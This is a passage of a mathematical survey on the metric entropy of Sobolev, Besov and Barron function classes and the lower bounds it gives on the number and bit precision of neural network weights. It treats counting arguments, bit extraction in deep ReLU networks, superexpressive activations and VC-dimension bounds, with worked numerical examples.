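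*Entropy numbers of weighted Sobolev classes on the unit sphere* (2019) proves such a result by allotting a separate number of bits to each frequency level. For the lower bound, it restricts the class to an N-dimensional space, where the problem reduces to covering an ℓ_p ball in the ℓ_q distance. The reduction contributes a factor N^{1/p−1/q}, which cancels the factor N^{1/q−1/p} from the covering. The dimension in the exponent is the dimension of the sphere's surface.

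### Hölder, Besov, mixed-smoothness and Barron classes

The table below gives the entropy exponents of the unit balls of other common classes of functions of d variables on a bounded domain. The mixed Sobolev row assumes periodic functions.

| Unit ball | Error measured in | Order of the entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Sobolev W^{s,p} | L^q, with 1/p − 1/q < s/d | ε^{−d/s} |
| Hölder, smoothness s | maximum norm | ε^{−d/s} |
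| Besov B^s_{p,θ} | L^q, with 1/p − 1/q < s/d | ε^{−d/s} |
| Mixed Sobolev, order r > 1/2, 2 ≤ p < ∞ | maximum norm | ε^{−1/r} (log 1/ε)^{d−1+1/(2r)} |
| Barron, activation max(t, 0)^k | L² | ε^{−2d/(d+2k+1)} |
| Spectral Barron, order s | L² | ε^{−2d/(d+2s)}, up to logarithms |

The Hölder row is Kolmogorov's result from the previous section. A Besov norm measures the L^p size of each frequency level ℓ, multiplies it by 2^{ℓs} and combines the levels using a further index θ, which does not affect the order of the entropy.

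Mixed smoothness of order r means control of up to r derivatives in every variable at once. For r = 1, the norm includes the derivative ∂₁∂₂⋯∂_d f, which has total order d. In the entropy of the mixed ball, the exponent of 1/ε is 1/r in every dimension. For whole r, the lower bound follows from an inclusion that Mao and Xu use for r = 2. Derivatives of total order up to rd include all the mixed ones, so the mixed ball contains the ball of H^{rd}, whose entropy exponent is d/(rd) = 1/r. The compactness condition doesn't depend on the dimension either. According to *Weyl and Bernstein Numbers of Embeddings of Sobolev Spaces* (2015), a mixed Sobolev space with 1 < p < ∞ embeds compactly in L^q exactly when r is greater than both 0 and 1/p − 1/q. *Maximally Spread Out Measures and Implications for Phase Transitions in Approximation Theory* (2026) shows that the entropy exponent becomes 1/(r −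 t) if the error norm controls mixed smoothness of order t < r.

The dimension still enters through the power of the logarithm. For errors in the maximum norm and d ≥ 3, the correct power was unknown until Bilyk, Neumayer and Ullrich proved the lower bound in *The small ball problem for the Brownian sheet* (2026). Their proof is a random version of the bump construction. It uses all dyadic rectangles of volume 2^{−n}, including long thin ones, instead of cubes of one size. There are about n^{d−1} shapes, with 2^n rectangles of each shape. Bumps of different shapes overlap and can cancel, so a careful choice of signs no longer guarantees a large distance.

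Bilyk and colleagues give each bump an independent Gaussian coefficient instead. They prove that the probability of the sum staying below a small multiple of n^{d/2} everywhere is exponentially small in the number of rectangles. Any ball of comparable radius therefore contains an exponentially small share of these random functions, so a cover needs exponentially many balls. For d = 10 and r = 1, the resulting logarithmic factor is (log 1/ε)^{9.5}, or about two million at ε = 0.01 with the natural logarithm.

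Barron classes consist of functions that networks with one hidden layer represent efficiently. The unit ball is the L² closure of all weighted averages of the functions ±max(w·x + b, 0)^k, where (w, b) has length 1. Siegel and Xu (2021) determined the order of its entropy in *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-widths*. For the ReLU (k = 1), the exponent is 2d/(d + 3), which is below 2 in every dimension. A Sobolev ball has the same exponent if s = (d + 3)/2, so for ten variables a Barron ball is about as large as a Sobolev ball with 6.5 derivatives. Mao and Xu therefore argue that shallow networks achieve dimension-independent rates because the class is small, not because the architecture is superior. The table also lists the spectral Barron class, which requires that the Fourier transform of f be integrable with weight (1 + |ω|²)^{s/2}.

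### Values at ε = 0.01

With all constants set to one, the formula ε^{−d/s} gives very different numbers of bits for different d and s. For functions that vanish at the boundary, an exact leading constant is also available. Allard and Bölcskei (2024), in *Entropy of Compact Operators with Applications to Landau-Pollak-Slepian Theory and Sobolev Spaces*, treat the Sobolev ball as an ellipsoid in L², whose semi-axes λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the eigenvalues of (1 + (−Δ)^s)^{−1/2}, where Δ is the Laplacian. Weyl's law gives the number of semi-axes longer than ε, and the entropy is approximately the sum of log₂(λ_n/ε) over these. The result is

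$$H(K;\varepsilon)\;\approx\;\frac{s\,\omega_d\,|\Omega|}{d\,(2\pi)^d\ln 2}\;\varepsilon^{-d/s},$$

where |Ω| is the volume of the domain and ω_d is the volume of the unit ball in d dimensions. On the unit cube this gives:

| d | s | ε^{−d/s} at ε = 0.01 | With the exact leading constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100 | 11 |
| 3 | 1 | 10⁶ | 8,100 |
| 10 | 1 | 10²⁰ | 3.8 × 10¹¹ |

Setting the constants to one overstates the leading term by a factor of about 9 in the first row and 260 million in the last, where it gives 12.5 million terabytes instead of 48 gigabytes. The bump construction underestimates the leading term. For d = s = 1 and φ(x) = sin(πx), it proves a lower bound of 0.013/ε bits, while the true value is close to 0.46/ε.

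Even with the exact constant, the formula describes only the limit of small ε. For d ≥ 3 and smooth boundaries, Allard and Bölcskei found the next term, which is negative and proportional to the surface area of the domain. The unit cube's edges violate the smoothness assumption, but if we insert its surface area, this term reduces the leading term at ε = 0.01 by about a tenth for d = 3 and by almost half for d = 10. The asymptotic formula is therefore only a rough guide at this ε.

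The accuracy 0.01 is also an absolute error, so its relative size differs between rows. For d = 10 and s = 1, the largest L² norm of any function in the ball that vanishes at the boundary is 1/√(1 + 10π²), or about 0.1, so an error of 0.01 is about ten per cent of even the largest norm. The figures are for the whole ball, and a particular function in it may need far fewer bits.

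## From entropy to a lower bound on network size

The entropy of a Sobolev ball K is measured in bits, while network size is usually measured in weights. To relate the two, we can use networks to encode the functions in K. The encoder finds a network that approximates f in K to within ε and writes out its weights in bits, and the decoder reads the weights and evaluates the network. By the coding theorem, this code needs at least H(K; ε) bits. An upper bound on the bits per weight then gives a lower bound on the number of weights.

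### The counting argument

From here on, M is the number of nonzero weights. The argument has four premises.

1. The target class K has entropy H(K; ε) ≥ c ε^{−d/s} for all small ε.
2. For every f in K, some network with at most M nonzero weights approximates f to within ε. The activation is the same for all f, but the number of layers and neurons and the positions of the nonzero weights may depend on f.
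3. Each nonzero weight takes at most τ = C log₂(1/ε) bits. Its value comes from a list of 2^τ numbers that may depend on ε but not on f.
4. Recording which weights are nonzero takes on the order of M log₂ M bits.

Weights that satisfy the third premise are called encodable. Under premises 2 to 4, at most C₁M(τ + log₂ M) bits describe a network, so

$$C_1 M\big(C\log_2(1/\varepsilon)+\log_2 M\big)\;\ge\;c\,\varepsilon^{-d/s}.$$

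If M ≥ ε^{−d/s}, there is nothing left to prove. Otherwise log₂ M is at most (d/s) log₂(1/ε), and dividing gives

$$M\;\ge\;\frac{c}{C_1\,(C+d/s)}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon^{-d/s}}{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

The premise about positions is a lemma in Petersen and Voigtlaender (2017), *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks*. A neuron whose incoming weights and bias are all zero outputs the activation's value at 0. If that value is 0, we can delete the neuron without changing the function. Every remaining neuron has a nonzero weight of its own, so there are at most M + d + 1 neurons, counting the d inputs. A row number and a column number, each at most 3dM, then locate a weight within its matrix. Gühring and Raslan point out that the activation need not vanish at 0, because we can also remove neurons that do not contribute to the next layer.

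A weight's position can take more bits to store than its value. For d = 2 and M = 1,000, the row and column numbers take 13 bits each, while log₂(1/ε) is below 7 at ε = 0.01. If the architecture is the same for all f, the positions don't need to be encoded, and the bound simplifies to M ≥ H(K; ε)/τ. If the weights also have 32 bits, the logarithm disappears and M must be at least of order ε^{−d/s}.

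Petersen and Voigtlaender developed the method from earlier work by Bölcskei, Grohs, Kutyniok and Petersen, and applied it to functions with jumps. A horizon function equals 1 where x₁ + γ(x₂, …, x_d) ≥ 0 and 0 elsewhere, for some γ of smoothness β. Two horizon functions with boundaries γ and ψ differ on a set of volume ‖γ − ψ‖_{L¹}, so their L^p distance is ‖γ − ψ‖_{L¹}^{1/p}. Approximating a horizon function to accuracy ε in L^p therefore requires approximating its boundary, a function of d − 1 variables, to accuracy ε^p in L¹. The entropy is of order ε^{−p(d−1)/β}, so the number of encodable weights must be at least of order ε^{−p(d−1)/β}/log₂(1/ε). The theorem holds for ReLU and every other activation function that vanishes at 0.

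Gühring and Raslan noticed that the proof hardly uses the horizon functions. Their version holds for any class whose entropy is at least of order ε^{−γ} in some norm, and it gives M ≥ C ε^{−γ}/log₂(1/ε). The activation only has to be smooth enough for the network's norm to be defined. For a Sobolev ball of smoothness s and an error norm that includes derivatives up to order t < s, γ is the entropy exponent d/(s − t) from the previous section.

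### Subtracting the entropy of the model class

A second route starts from models with real parameters and makes no assumption about bits. It rests on a lemma of Mao and Xu. Let 𝓑 be a set of targets and 𝓐 a set of models in the same normed space. Then for every m,

$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal{B}}\,\inf_{g\in\mathcal{A}}\|f-g\|\;\ge\;\varepsilon_m(\mathcal{B})-\varepsilon_m(\mathcal{A}).$$

To prove it, let E be the left side and let η > 0. We can cover 𝓐 by 2^m balls of radius ε_m(𝓐) + η. Every f in 𝓑 is within E + η of some g in 𝓐, and this g lies in one of the balls. So f is within E + ε_m(𝓐) + 2η of that ball's centre. Balls of this larger radius around the same 2^m centres therefore cover 𝓑, which gives ε_m(𝓑) ≤ E + ε_m(𝓐) + 2η. Letting η tend to 0 proves the lemma.

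We apply the lemma to the functions of slope at most 1 with f(0) = 0, for which ε_m = 1/(m + 1) exactly. Let the models have ten parameters in [−1, 1], and suppose that moving every parameter by at most δ moves the function by at most δ in the maximum norm. With nine bits per parameter we can round each one to within 2^{−9}, so ε₉₀(𝓐) ≤ 1/512. The lemma then gives a worst-case error of at least 1/91 − 1/512, or about 0.009, for every such family, even with exact real parameters. Linear interpolation between ten equally spaced values is a family of this kind, and its worst-case error is 0.05. The gap arises mostly because the lower bound allows for models that use all nine bits of every parameter, and interpolation uses them less efficiently.

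The lemma gives a useful bound only if the model class has finite entropy numbers. If the parameters range over all real numbers, ε_m(𝓐) is usually infinite and the inequality holds trivially.

### Stability decides the number of bits

Both routes depend on how strongly a model reacts to small changes in its parameters. Suppose that the M parameters lie in [−R, R] and that

$$\|\Phi(\cdot\,;\theta)-\Phi(\cdot\,;\theta')\|\;\le\;\Lambda\,\max_i|\theta_i-\theta_i'| .$$

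Cut [−R, R] into 2^τ equal intervals and round each parameter to the midpoint of its interval. This moves a parameter by at most R2^{−τ} and the function by at most ΛR2^{−τ}. So

$$\tau=\big\lceil\log_2(\Lambda R/\varepsilon)\big\rceil$$

bits per parameter keep the rounding error below ε. The weights are then encodable whenever Λ and R grow no faster than a power of 1/ε.

The same rounding shows that Mτ bits cover the model class to within ΛR2^{−τ}. For a Sobolev ball, whose entropy numbers are at least of order m^{−s/d}, the lemma of Mao and Xu gives

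$$\text{error}\;\ge\;c\,(M\tau)^{-s/d}-\Lambda R\,2^{-\tau}.$$

If ΛR is at most a power of M, we can choose τ of order log M so that the second term is less than half the first. The error is then at least of order (M log M)^{−s/d}. Solving for M again gives a lower bound of order ε^{−d/s}/log(1/ε), this time from a bound on stability.

For orthonormal Legendre polynomials, R = 1 and Λ = √M. Reaching accuracy M^{−s/d} therefore takes about (1/2 + s/d) log₂ M bits per coefficient, the same as for Fourier coefficients all stored with equal precision.

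Piecewise-linear finite elements are more stable. The hat functions are non-negative and add up to 1, so changing every coefficient by at most δ changes the function by at most δ, and Λ = 1 on the unit cube. Each hat covers a volume of about 1/M, so a function with bounded L² norm has coefficients of order at most √M. The error on the unit ball of H² is of order M^{−2/d}, so (1/2 + 2/d) log₂ M bits per coefficient are enough, up to a constant.

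A shallow network is a sum of n terms a_j max(w_j·x + b_j, 0)^k. Let each vector (w_j, b_j) have length 1 and let the |a_j| add up to at most R. Changing every a_j by δ changes the sum by at most a constant times nδ. Changing every w_j and b_j by δ changes it by a constant times Rδ, because each term's change carries the factor |a_j|. So Λ is at most of order M, where M = (d + 2)n. On a Barron class, Mao and Xu arrive at

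$$\tau=\Big(\tfrac32+\tfrac{2k+1}{2d}\Big)\log_2 M+\text{const}.$$

With d = 10, k = 1 and 1,000 neurons, this is 22 bits plus the constant. Without the bound on the |a_j|, large coefficients of opposite sign could cancel and the estimate would fail.

The table gives the rates Mao and Xu obtain when they round every parameter of a given method to the same number of bits.

| Method | Target class | Error with M parameters | Error with B bits |
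|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | H^s | M^{−s/d} | (B/log B)^{−s/d} |
| Piecewise-linear finite elements | H² | M^{−2/d} | (B/log B)^{−2/d} |
| Interpolation with finitely smooth kernels | H^s, s > d/2, up to a limit set by the kernel | M^{−s/d} | (B/log B)^{−s/d} |
| Sparse grids | two derivatives in every variable at once | M^{−2}(log M)^{3(d−1)} | B^{−2}(log B)^{3d−1} |
| Shallow networks | Barron, activation max(t, 0)^k | M^{−1/2−(2k+1)/(2d)} | (B/log B)^{−1/2−(2k+1)/(2d)} |

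The number of bits per coefficient can be large even if it grows only logarithmically with M. For interpolation with a kernel whose Fourier transform decays like |ω|^{−2σ}, Mao and Xu show that ((2σ + s)/d + 1/2) log₂ M bits are enough, a count this high because the coefficients can grow like M^{2σ/d−1/2}. For d = 1, σ = s = 4 and M = 1,000, this is about 125 bits per coefficient, nearly twice the 64 bits of a double-precision number.

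Depth affects stability much more than width does. For a fully connected ReLU network with L hidden layers of width W and weights of size at most R ≥ 1, Mao and Xu show that Λ is at most of order (L + 1)(W + 1)^{L+1}R^{L+1}. The number of bits that suffices for each weight therefore grows in proportion to L. With W = 100 and R = 1, each extra layer adds up to 6.7 bits per weight. If the depth stays fixed as ε shrinks, it adds only a constant number of bits per weight. Petersen and Voigtlaender conclude that, at bounded depth and with a Lipschitz activation, encodable weights are essentially equivalent to weights bounded by a power of 1/ε. The equivalence can fail when the depth grows with the accuracy, and the depth does grow this way in the deep networks that beat the rate ε^{−d/s} in the number of real parameters.

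### An example with d = 2, s = 2 and ε = 0.01

For these values ε^{−d/s} is 100 and log₂(1/ε) is 6.6, so the lower bound with all constants set to one is 15 weights. We can check it on a concrete set. Let K contain the functions on the unit square that vanish on the boundary and satisfy ‖u‖² + ‖Δu‖² ≤ 1. In the orthonormal basis 2 sin(πjx) sin(πky), the coefficient a_{jk} of such a function satisfies

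$$|a_{jk}|\;\le\;\lambda_{jk}=\big(1+\pi^4(j^2+k^2)^2\big)^{-1/2}.$$

Only six of these limits exceed 0.01, namely 0.051 for (1,1), 0.020 for (1,2) and (2,1), 0.0127 for (2,2) and 0.0101 for (1,3) and (3,1). Dropping all other coefficients adds an L² error of at most 0.0078. The squares of this error and the rounding error add, so the rounding error may be as large as 0.0062, or about 0.0025 per coefficient. The six coefficients then need 20, 8, 8, 5, 4 and 4 possible values, and encoding them takes 5 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 18 bits.

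We get the lower bound by comparing volumes. The six coefficients of functions in K fill an ellipsoid with semi-axes λ_{jk}, and its volume is 27 times that of a six-dimensional ball of radius 0.01. A cover therefore needs at least 27 such balls, and specifying one of them takes at least 5 bits.

So the shortest code for K has between 5 and 18 bits. Six adjustable weights in front of six fixed sine functions are enough, so the figure of 15 weights is wrong for this set. The counting argument cannot rule out a network with a single seven-bit weight, so it places no useful limit on network size at one per cent accuracy in two dimensions with two derivatives.

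The bound becomes informative at higher accuracy. For ε = 0.0001, 764 semi-axes exceed ε, and the volume comparison gives at least 1,060 bits. With 14 bits per weight and a fixed architecture, a model needs at least 76 weights. A model built from the 764 sine functions, each scaled by its λ_{jk}, reaches this accuracy with 764 weights of 14 bits. The logarithm in the bound accounts for the factor of ten between 76 and 764, since the lower bound works out to 1.4 bits per coefficient and we allowed 14 bits per weight.

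### Where upper and lower bounds meet

For smooth functions, networks with encodable weights attain the lower bound up to a factor of log₂(1/ε). Petersen and Voigtlaender approximate every function of Hölder smoothness β to L^p error ε, for finite p, using ReLU networks with at most c ε^{−d/β} nonzero encodable weights. These networks have at most (2 + ⌈log₂ β⌉)(11 + β/d) layers at any accuracy, which is 36 for β = d = 2. Petersen and Voigtlaender's upper and lower bounds for horizon functions also differ only by a factor of log₂(1/ε).

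Gühring and Raslan extend the upper bound to errors that include derivatives, and the result depends on the activation. Powers of the ReLU, max(x, 0)^j with j ≥ 2, reach the exponent d/(s − t) for every t up to j. For tanh and the logistic function, the exponent is d/s when t = 0 and d/(s − t − μ) when t ≥ 1, where μ > 0 can be arbitrarily small. In these constructions, only the last layer depends on f. The earlier layers provide the same localised polynomials for every target, much like a finite element basis.

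Shallow networks have nearly matching bounds on Barron classes. Mao and Xu combine the entropy found by Siegel and Xu with the lemma on model classes and find that the worst-case error lies between

$$(M\log M)^{-\frac12-\frac{2k+1}{2d}}\quad\text{and}\quad M^{-\frac12-\frac{2k+1}{2d}},$$

up to constants. They also report a 2025 result by Liu, Mao and Xu for networks whose inner weights w_j and b_j are fixed in advance. Training only the coefficients a_j gives the same rate on the Sobolev ball with s = (d + 2k + 1)/2, which has the same entropy exponent. The corresponding ball for d = 3 and k = 1 has s = 3, and the error is of order 1/M. Piecewise-linear finite elements cannot use the third derivative, and their error stays of order M^{−2/3}. With constants set to one, an error of 0.001 takes 1,000 coefficients in the first case and about 32,000 in the second. A method can thus fall well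 short of the entropy bound because its building blocks are too crude for the class.

For the spectral Barron class of order s, Lu and Huang (2025), in *Approximation Rates of Shallow Neural Networks*, obtain an L² error of order n^{−1/2−s/d} using n neurons with complex exponentials as the activation. This exponent matches the entropy of the class, so if the frequencies are at most a power of n, the rate can be improved by at most a logarithmic factor. Their own argument that certain rates are optimal is not reliable, since one of their examples ends with an error that grows like √n, although the zero network has a bounded error.

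The known approximation rates for ReLU-type networks are slower on the same classes. For the activation max(t, 0)^k and s = (d + 1)(k + 1), the best upper bound that Mao and Xu quote is M^{−(k+1)} log M, while the entropy bound has the exponent (k + 1)(d + 1)/d + 1/2. For d = 10 and k = 1, these exponents are 2 and 2.7. Mao and Xu suspect that the upper bound can be improved.

The gap is wider when every weight has a single bit. Güntürk and Li (2023), in *Approximation of functions with one-bit neural networks*, allow only the weights ±1 with a quadratic activation, or ±1/2 with the ReLU. Away from the boundary of the cube, they approximate functions with s continuous derivatives to accuracy ε using O(ε^{−2d/s}) parameters in the quadratic case and a further factor of log(1/ε) for the ReLU. The counting bound is only of order ε^{−d/s}, up to the logarithm. For d = s = 2 and ε = 0.01, ε^{−2d/s}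 is 10,000 and ε^{−d/s} is 100. The networks compute sums of Bernstein polynomials with coefficients ±1. According to Güntürk and Li, the one-variable polynomials of order n span a space whose numerical rank is only about √n. Most of the coefficients are therefore redundant, which makes such crude rounding possible. The counting argument does not settle whether a better one-bit construction exists.

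The upper and lower bounds for encodable weights differ by a logarithmic factor because the lower bound allows each weight to carry log₂(1/ε) bits of information about f, whereas most weights in a standard construction carry only a few. To remove this factor, a network would have to pack several coefficients into one weight and unpack them in its layers, and its weights would then jump as f varies. Petersen and Voigtlaender cite a construction by Yarotsky in which deep ReLU networks save a logarithmic factor with weights that depend discontinuously on the target.

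## Networks with unrestricted real parameters

The lower bound of order ε^{−d/s}/log₂(1/ε) on the number of weights M depends on each weight taking at most C log₂(1/ε) bits. A real number has infinitely many digits, and a network that can use them may need far fewer weights. The entropy of the target class still limits the total number of bits, but no longer the number of parameters. With some activations, a fixed number of parameters can reach any accuracy. ReLU networks still have to grow as ε decreases, but the exponent in the required size falls from d/s to d/(2s).

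### Three parameters for every continuous function

The simplest example, from *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), uses an activation σ specially built from a list of polynomials p₁, p₂, … that come arbitrarily close to every continuous function on [0,1]. On each interval [2i, 2i + 1], σ is a shifted copy of p_i, and it is linear in between. A single neuron σ(x + 2i) then reproduces p_i on [0,1], so the shift 2i is the only parameter that depends on the target. Approximating every function in a class K to accuracy ε requires at least N(K; ε) different shifts, so writing down the largest takes about H(K; ε) bits or more.

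Mao and Xu give an example with familiar functions. The networks

$$\theta_1\cos\big(\theta_2\cos(\lfloor\theta_3x\rfloor)\big),\qquad \theta_1,\theta_2,\theta_3\in\mathbb{R},$$

are dense in C([0,1]), the continuous functions on [0,1] with the maximum norm. Here ⌊t⌋ is the largest integer not above t. To see why they are dense, set θ₃ = n for a whole number n. The network is then constant on each interval [j/n, (j+1)/n), with the value θ₁cos(θ₂ cos j). Let θ₁ be the maximum of |f|. It remains to find one number θ₂ for which cos(θ₂ cos j) is close to a prescribed value y_j in [−1,1] for every j from 0 to n.

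Such a θ₂ exists because the numbers cos 0, cos 1, …, cos n are rationally independent, meaning that a linear combination of them with rational coefficients is zero only if all the coefficients are zero. Each cos j is a polynomial of degree j in cos 1 with integer coefficients, so any other combination equal to zero would make cos 1 algebraic, but cos 1 is transcendental. Kronecker's theorem then implies that, for any list of n + 1 angles, some real θ₂ brings θ₂ cos 0, …, θ₂ cos n arbitrarily close to them modulo 2π.

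For the functions with f(0) = 0 and slope at most 1, we can fix θ₁ = 1 and θ₃ = 100 and require accuracy ε = 0.01. A function in the class changes by at most 0.005 between the middle of an interval and its ends, so θ₂ must match 101 values to within 0.005. The entropy of the class at this accuracy is exactly 99 bits. Only θ₂ depends on f, so it must be able to take at least 2^99 different values, which is more than a 64-bit number allows. For a target that stays near zero, each of the 101 conditions holds for a fraction 0.01/π of all θ₂, and all of them hold together for a fraction of about 10^{−252}. A suitable θ₂ is therefore likely to have some 250 digits before the decimal point.

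### Which activations are super-expressive

Yarotsky (2021), in *Elementary superexpressive activations*, calls a finite family of activations superexpressive if, for each input dimension d, one fixed architecture with these activations can approximate every continuous function on [0,1]^d to any accuracy by changing only its weights. Maiorov and Pinkus proved in 1999 that such activations exist, by joining pieces of a dense list of functions as in the example above. Yarotsky found elementary examples. The pair sin and arcsin is superexpressive, and so is the floor function together with any function that is analytic and not a polynomial on some interval. The proof generalises the cosine argument by using an extra weight to make the relevant values rationally independent.

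Several variables cause no new difficulty, because of the theorem that Kolmogorov proved in 1957. In the form that Yarotsky uses, every continuous function on [0,1]^d can be written as

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{2d+1}g\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{d}\lambda_j\,\chi_i(x_j)\Big),$$

where only the one-variable function g depends on f. Replacing g and the χ_i by one-variable networks gives an architecture with a number of neurons of order d². For one explicit activation, *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks* (2026) quotes a width of 36d(2d + 1) and a depth of 11, which is 360 neurons per layer for d = 2. *Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy* (2026) shows that networks of fixed size with the same activation can also match first derivatives, if the target has two bounded derivatives. Super-expressive neural operators exist as well.

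Most activations in practical use are not superexpressive. Khovanskii's theorem on zeros of elementary functions bounds the number of isolated zeros of a network built from functions such as the exponential, the logistic function or tanh, and the bound depends only on the architecture. The target sin(2πkx) changes sign about 2k times on [0,1], and any approximation with an error below 1 must do the same. A fixed architecture therefore cannot reach this accuracy once k is large enough. The bound does not apply to networks containing a sine, because a larger weight inside the sine produces more zeros.

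### How deep ReLU networks extract bits

ReLU networks with M weights can reach an error of order M^{−2s/d} on functions with s derivatives, compared with M^{−s/d} for polynomials or finite elements. *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2018) proved this for smoothness s ≤ 1, and *The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks* (Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk, 2019) extended it to every s > 0. Both measure the error in the maximum norm on Hölder balls. Mao and Xu quote the same rate for the ball of H^s with the error in L².

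The method is called bit extraction, and the case d = s = 1 shows how it works. Let f have slope at most 1 on [0,1].

- Cut [0,1] into n cells and each cell into n steps of length h = 1/n².
- Round f down to a multiple of h at every step. From one step to the next, f changes by at most h, so the rounded value changes by −h, 0 or h.
- For each cell, keep the value at its left end in one weight. Add 1 to each of the n changes, counted in units of h, and write the results as the base-3 digits of a second weight b.

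If a cell has the four changes +1, 0, −1, +1, the digits are 2, 1, 0, 2 and b = 65/81. To recover the digits, the network multiplies b by 3 and gets about 2.41, whose integer part 2 is the first digit. It then multiplies the remainder 11/27 by 3 and gets about 1.22, whose integer part 1 is the second digit, and so on. A ReLU network can compute these integer parts with steep ramps that rise by 1 just before 1 and just before 2. With n digits, the numbers being rounded down stay at least 3^{−n} or so away from the next integer, so none of them falls on a ramp if the slope is above about 3^n.

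Reading each digit takes a fixed number of neurons, so reading n digits takes order n layers and order n weights. The network needs only one decoder, because its first layers find the cell that contains x and pass on the weights for that cell. The whole network has order n weights and an error of order 1/n². Yarotsky's full construction also splits f into pieces supported on separate patches, so that the network's output doesn't jump between patches.

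For general d and s, reaching accuracy ε takes about ε^{−d/s} small patches, each with its own Taylor polynomial. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk order the patches so that consecutive ones are neighbours. The rounded Taylor coefficients on one patch then determine those on the next up to a bounded number of choices, so the coefficients for k patches take only order k bits. If each weight encodes k patches, there are about ε^{−d/s}/k such weights, and the decoder has about k layers. The sum of these two numbers is smallest when they are equal, at k = ε^{−d/(2s)}.

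For any p between s/d and 2s/d, Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk reach the rate M^{−p} using ReLU networks with M weights and depth of order M^{pd/s−1}. No ReLU network can reach the same rate with less depth, up to a logarithmic factor. At p = 2s/d, the depth is proportional to M. Standard fully connected networks of width 2d + 10 reach the rate M^{−2s/d} for every s, up to a logarithmic factor.

### What the deep networks cost in bits

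For d = 2, s = 1 and ε = 0.01, with all constants set to one, the deep network has ε^{−d/(2s)} = 100 weights and the entropy of the class is ε^{−d/s} = 10,000 bits. Encoding the weights must therefore take at least 100 bits per weight on average.

Mao and Xu arrive at a much higher cost. They start from networks of fixed width whose depth is of order M and whose weights may be as large as 2^{cM}. Their stability factor for width W, depth L and weights up to R, which is of order (L + 1)(W + 1)^{L+1}R^{L+1}, then has a logarithm of order M². They therefore use about M² bits per weight, or B ≈ M³ bits in total, and the error becomes

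$$M^{-2s/d}\approx B^{-2s/(3d)},\qquad\text{while entropy permits}\qquad B^{-s/d}.$$

In the example, the deep network has 100 weights of 10,000 bits each, a million bits in total, which is 100 times the entropy. It therefore needs more bits than a polynomial with rounded coefficients. Mao and Xu remark that their bound on the size of the weights may not be sharp and that a more refined construction could improve the exponent.

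Counting the digits in the construction directly removes most of the gap. The encoding weights have finitely many base-3 digits, so they need no rounding. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk count ε^{−d/(2s)} of these weights with about ε^{−d/(2s)} bits each, for a total that matches the entropy up to a constant. The other weights in the decoder are the same for every target. Mao and Xu's estimate is higher because it allows for the worst possible perturbation of every weight.

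*Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* (Ou, Schenkel and Bölcskei, 2024) closes the gap differently, by refining bit extraction so that no weight exceeds 1 in absolute value. For functions on [0,1] with slope at most 1, the error is still of order 1/(W²L² log W). At fixed width, the stability factor then grows only like (W + 1)^{L+1}, so Mao and Xu's rounding argument needs only order L bits per weight. The total is of order L² bits for an error of order 1/L², which is consistent with the entropy lower bound. Ou and colleagues state that their results extend readily to Lipschitz functions on cubes of any dimension. Mao and Xu leave the question open for Sobolev balls with the error measured in the L² norm.

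Ou and colleagues also determine how the error changes as the number b of bits per weight increases at fixed width and depth. The error first falls exponentially in b, while it is limited by the network's inability to produce fine enough values. It then falls polynomially, and in this range the networks use their memory optimally. Beyond a certain precision, more bits do not help, because the architecture cannot decode them. Within the optimal range, a network with high-precision weights can be turned into a deeper one with low-precision weights that computes the same function with a comparable total number of bits.

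A periodic activation shortens the decoder because a sine of a large multiple of the weight gives direct access to a distant digit, whereas a ReLU network extracts the digits one after another. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk prove that networks with both ReLU and a periodic activation reach an error of exp(−c√M) while storing all the information about the target in one weight. They regard the model as purely theoretical, since it requires neurons that compute a periodic function exactly.

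Cheng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity*, reach the entropy bound with a fixed number of neurons, d in the first hidden layer and one in the second. For functions of Hölder smoothness α ≤ 1, their network needs on the order of ε^{−d/α} bits, almost all of them held in one integer.

- Cut the cube into a grid of cells. The first layer applies the floor function to each coordinate, which gives the number of the cell that contains x.
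- Link each cell to a neighbouring one so that every cell has a path back to the first. The rounded values of f on linked cells differ by at most two rounding steps, so each difference is one base-5 digit.
- Write all the differences as the digits of one integer. The second layer adds this integer to the cell number, and its activation returns the sum of the differences along the cell's path.

For d = 2, slope at most 1 and ε = 0.01, the grid has 40,401 cells and the integer has about 94,000 bits. The activation has the output for every grid and every possible integer built in, so it serves as the unrestricted decoder in the coding theorem, and its complexity does not count towards the bits. Cheng and colleagues checked the formulas in exact arithmetic with integers of around ten million bits. They also prove that d + 1 is the smallest possible number of neurons when d ≥ 2, and that no fixed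 architecture with rational weights can use fewer than order ε^{−d/α} bits, whatever its activation. Whether a fixed-size network can reach order ε^{−d/s} bits for smoothness s > 1 is open. Their network is constant on each cell, so it needs at least order ε^{−d} bits however smooth the target is.

The table compares the weights that depend on the target in each kind of network. The last column is for d = 2, s = 1 and ε = 0.01, with constants set to one.

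| Network | Target-dependent weights | Bits in each | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow ReLU | ε^{−d/s} | log(1/ε) | 10,000 × 7 |
| Deep ReLU | ε^{−d/(2s)} | ε^{−d/(2s)} | 100 × 100 |
| Deep, ReLU and periodic | 1 | ε^{−d/s} log(1/ε) | 1 × 66,000 |
| Cheng and colleagues, s ≤ 1 | 1, and a short bias | ε^{−d/s} | 1 × 10,000 |

### A lower bound from the VC dimension

For ReLU networks, a lower bound on M holds even when the weights are arbitrary real numbers. Since there are infinitely many such networks, the proof counts the sign patterns they can produce at finitely many points. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of an architecture is the largest number m such that, at some m inputs, the network's output can take all 2^m combinations of signs as the weights vary.

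We reuse the signed bumps from the entropy of a Sobolev ball, now in the maximum norm. Each of n^d cells contains one bump, with height about n^{−s} and sign σ_j. If an architecture approximates all these functions with an error ε smaller than the height, its output has the sign σ_j at the centre of every cell, so its VC dimension is at least n^d. Taking n as large as this condition allows makes n^d of order ε^{−d/s}.

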